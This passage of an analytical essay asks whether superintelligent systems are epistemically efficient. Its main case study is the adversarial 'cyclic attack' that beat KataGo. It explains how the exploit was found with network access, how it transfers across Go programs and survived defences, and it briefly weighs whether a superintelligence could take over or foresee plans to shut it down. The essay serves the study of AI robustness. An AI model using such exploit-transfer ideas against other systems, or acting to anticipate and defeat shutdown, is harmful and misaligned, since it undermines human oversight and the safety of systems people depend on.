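Tessa accepts that other masters might find weaknesses in Assi's play, but she argues that Humman couldn't detect or exploit them. She expects people to be in Humman's position when they face a superintelligence. KataGo complicates the comparison because the program that found its weakness plays like a beginner against everyone else. Finding the weakness took a lot of computation and access to KataGo's network, but not general skill at Go.

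### A proof that a superintelligence would correct itself

One comment on the Arbital page offers a short proof that superintelligences are efficient at all tasks. It rests on two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias that it knew about.
2. Superintelligences are by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in their own predictions.

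Suppose a person can predict an error in a superintelligence's estimate. By the second premise, the superintelligence can predict it too. By the first, it would already have corrected it. The person therefore can't have found such an error. In the notation used earlier, if the person works out that

E[ *V* − *v* | *I* ] = δ

the superintelligence can also work out δ, and will give *v* + δ as its estimate instead of *v*.

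KataGo doesn't satisfy the second premise. Its network estimates the result of the game, but the program doesn't estimate whether that number is likely to be too high or too low in a given kind of position. Its search comes closest, and Wang and colleagues describe it as a form of self-reflection. But the search relies on the same network, so it finds no error to correct while the network keeps rating the ring as safe.

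KataGo isn't a superintelligence, so the proof's premise doesn't apply to it. But this makes the proof less useful, because if superintelligences are better at predicting their own errors by definition, we need separate evidence that a particular AI meets the definition. Great strength at a task isn't enough, since KataGo is far better at Go than any person, yet someone who has learned about the rings is better at predicting where KataGo will go wrong.

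The word "better" in the second premise could also mean either better on average or better in every kind of situation. Suppose an AI predicts its own errors better than people do in 999 out of 1,000 kinds of situation, while people do better in the remaining one. The AI is then much better on average, but it still makes an error that people can predict. To rule this out, the proof must assume that the AI is at least as good as people in every kind of situation, which is close to assuming that it is efficient.

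The first premise can fail too, because correcting a known bias may take resources. Wu suspects that counting liberties correctly around large loops would use more of KataGo's network and be harder to learn, which presumably isn't worthwhile while such loops are so rare. An AI with limited computing power might detect such a bias in itself and leave it uncorrected for the same reason. That would be sensible until somebody started to exploit the bias.

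### Evidence that ability does not bring robustness

Wang and colleagues conclude that more capable systems are not always adequately robust. They chose KataGo as a case where capability and robustness should go together. It was superhuman by a large margin, and because Go is a contest, it had trained throughout against an opponent trying to beat it. They reasoned that if an attack worked even on KataGo, many other systems would probably be vulnerable. They also note that some image classifiers match or surpass people in certain settings, yet deliberately altered pictures can still fool them.

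One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that superhuman ability guarantees efficiency, but it is much weaker evidence of how often superhuman systems are inefficient. Several other Go programs share KataGo's weakness, but they don't add much independent evidence, because they learned in similar ways. Wu tried positions with rings on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, which are separate attempts to reproduce DeepMind's method. All three misjudged the positions as badly as KataGo did. A member of Wang's team describes a video in which the Chinese programs Golaxy and Fine Art also misjudge such positions.

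A shared weakness is hard to find by comparing programs, because they all give the same wrong answer. It also helps attackers. Wang and colleagues warn that somebody could find an exploit in an openly available system and use it to attack a closed one. The adversary scored 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, and a person who scored that against the world's top player would rank among roughly the best 250 players.

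*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* draws a different lesson from the same games. Its title is true only if "superhuman" means that no person can reliably win, because KataGo is stronger than anyone in normal games. The essayist is more interested in what KataGo had learned. Liberties, living groups and dead groups are among the first ideas human players learn, and the essayist had been completely certain that the best programs had learned them too. KataGo had instead learned something similar that worked in almost every training game but failed when a group formed a large ring.

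The essayist counts this against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds roughly that different learning systems, including people, tend to learn the same basic concepts. If general AI systems also learn near-copies of human concepts, they could agree with people in every case anyone has checked and still disagree in unfamiliar ones. Such disagreements would often be errors that people could predict once they had found the kind of case where they occur.

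In early 2023, the essayist thought KataGo might have either one or two bugs that further training would remove, or so many errors that somebody could always find another exploit. Later experiments fit the second possibility better, because attackers beat every defence the researchers tested. But most of the new attacks also captured rings, so they may all exploit versions of one stubborn error.

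### Do arguments about AI safety need efficiency?

A critic commenting on the Arbital article doubts that the question matters much. The critic interprets epistemic efficiency as roughly "smarter in every way" and has seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depend on it. To the critic, neither an AI's economic value nor the problem of making it safe seems to change fundamentally at that threshold. The critic thinks many interesting consequences would follow from efficiency, but almost none of them require it.

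The critic even thinks that assuming an agent is smarter in every way makes the safety problem easier. One plausible reason is that such an agent wouldn't make mistakes that its designers could have warned it about. As a first step, the critic would assume something weaker, such as epistemic efficiency relative to an average college graduate. At Go, KataGo would easily meet that standard relative to any graduate who hadn't heard of the cyclic attack.

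The commenter who defends efficiency concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. Tessa similarly doubts that a superintelligence would need to win every contest of wits with people before it could take over. A weakness also gives little protection to people who don't know about it. If one in a thousand of KataGo's opponents knew the cyclic attack and always won with it, and KataGo beat all the others, it would still score 99.9%.

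Some arguments do rely on the strong version. One reader of *The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* describes warning a younger colleague about superintelligence. The colleague suggested pulling the plug, using nuclear weapons or taking a sledgehammer to the computer. The reader answered that a superintelligence is by definition smarter than anyone, so it would already have prepared for any plan a person could come up with. This amounts to claiming that a superintelligence is efficient relative to everyone. But KataGo was much better at Go than Pelrine and still wasn't prepared for his plan.

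The reader could have argued more modestly that pulling the plug is one of the first ideas that would occur to anybody, so even an AI with many blind spots would probably have taken it into account. Similarly, Wang and colleagues note that self-play in Go tends to find the exploits that are easy to discover, and training then removes them. The remaining exploits are ones that neither side came across in training, and it took a dedicated search to find one that people could use.

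### From board games to wider domains

A general AI would have some advantages that KataGo lacks. For example, it could learn about the cyclic attack by reading the paper, while KataGo could learn about it only through training games or changes its developers made.

A general AI might also notice that it had lost unexpectedly and change its behaviour. Wang and colleagues assumed a fixed victim, which they describe as the common case of a trained model whose weights don't change after release. If an exploit works 97% of the time, a fixed agent loses about 97 of 100 encounters, while an agent that repairs the fault after its first loss loses only once. That advantage disappears if the first loss decides everything, and it shrinks if the repair blocks only the version of the exploit the agent has seen. KataGo's developers ran into this second problem when new versions of the attack kept getting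 past their training.

Outsiders can help to correct a market's errors. Traders who notice that a share is too cheap can profit by buying it, which pushes the price up. Yudkowsky contrasts this with companies, whose share prices often jump when they dismiss a chief executive or correct some other mistake that many investors had recognised for years. The mistake persisted because investors couldn't profit by correcting it themselves. Self-play has no outsiders, because both players use the same network and share its misjudgements. A general AI that dealt with millions of people would meet many more who had a reason to look for its errors, but it would benefit only if it could recognise those errors and learn from them.

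Attackers may also find it harder to prepare against a general AI. The adversary could practise against a copy of KataGo's network, but people facing a general AI might not have a copy. A weakness found under artificial conditions might not help them either. Lan and colleagues made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits by adding two carefully chosen moves to the board. Wang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because one of those moves was KataGo's own, and an attacker who could choose KataGo's moves could make it resign.

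Other differences between games and the wider world make efficiency less likely. Board games are unusually easy to learn from because the rules never change, the goal is clear, every game has a definite result, and a computer can easily play millions of them. KataGo played 57 million training games and still misjudged a basic feature of Go. A general AI would have far fewer examples for many of its decisions, and a plan that takes years may give it only one result to learn from. Its opponents would also have more freedom than a Go player, who can only place a stone or pass.

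The presumption that an odd choice must be a clever one seems weaker even for tasks slightly different from board games. A reader of the Arbital article compares chess engines with Google Maps, and guesses that when Google Maps gives directions that look stupid, there is about a 40% chance that they are. Finding a route has nearly as clear a goal as chess. One difference is that a chess engine can see the whole board, while a navigation program has incomplete information about the roads.

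A rare blind spot matters more when someone is trying to exploit it. When an AI has no opponent, as when it counts the hydrogen atoms in a star, it meets unusual cases only as often as they occur naturally, so its average record is a reasonable guide to its future performance. An automated trading system has opponents who can profit by steering it towards its mistakes, as the adversary did with KataGo. Wang and colleagues name trading and autonomous vehicles as areas in which failures like KataGo's could have dire consequences. Most people on the road aren't trying to make a self-driving car crash, but someone who learned how might be able to do it to every car running the same software.
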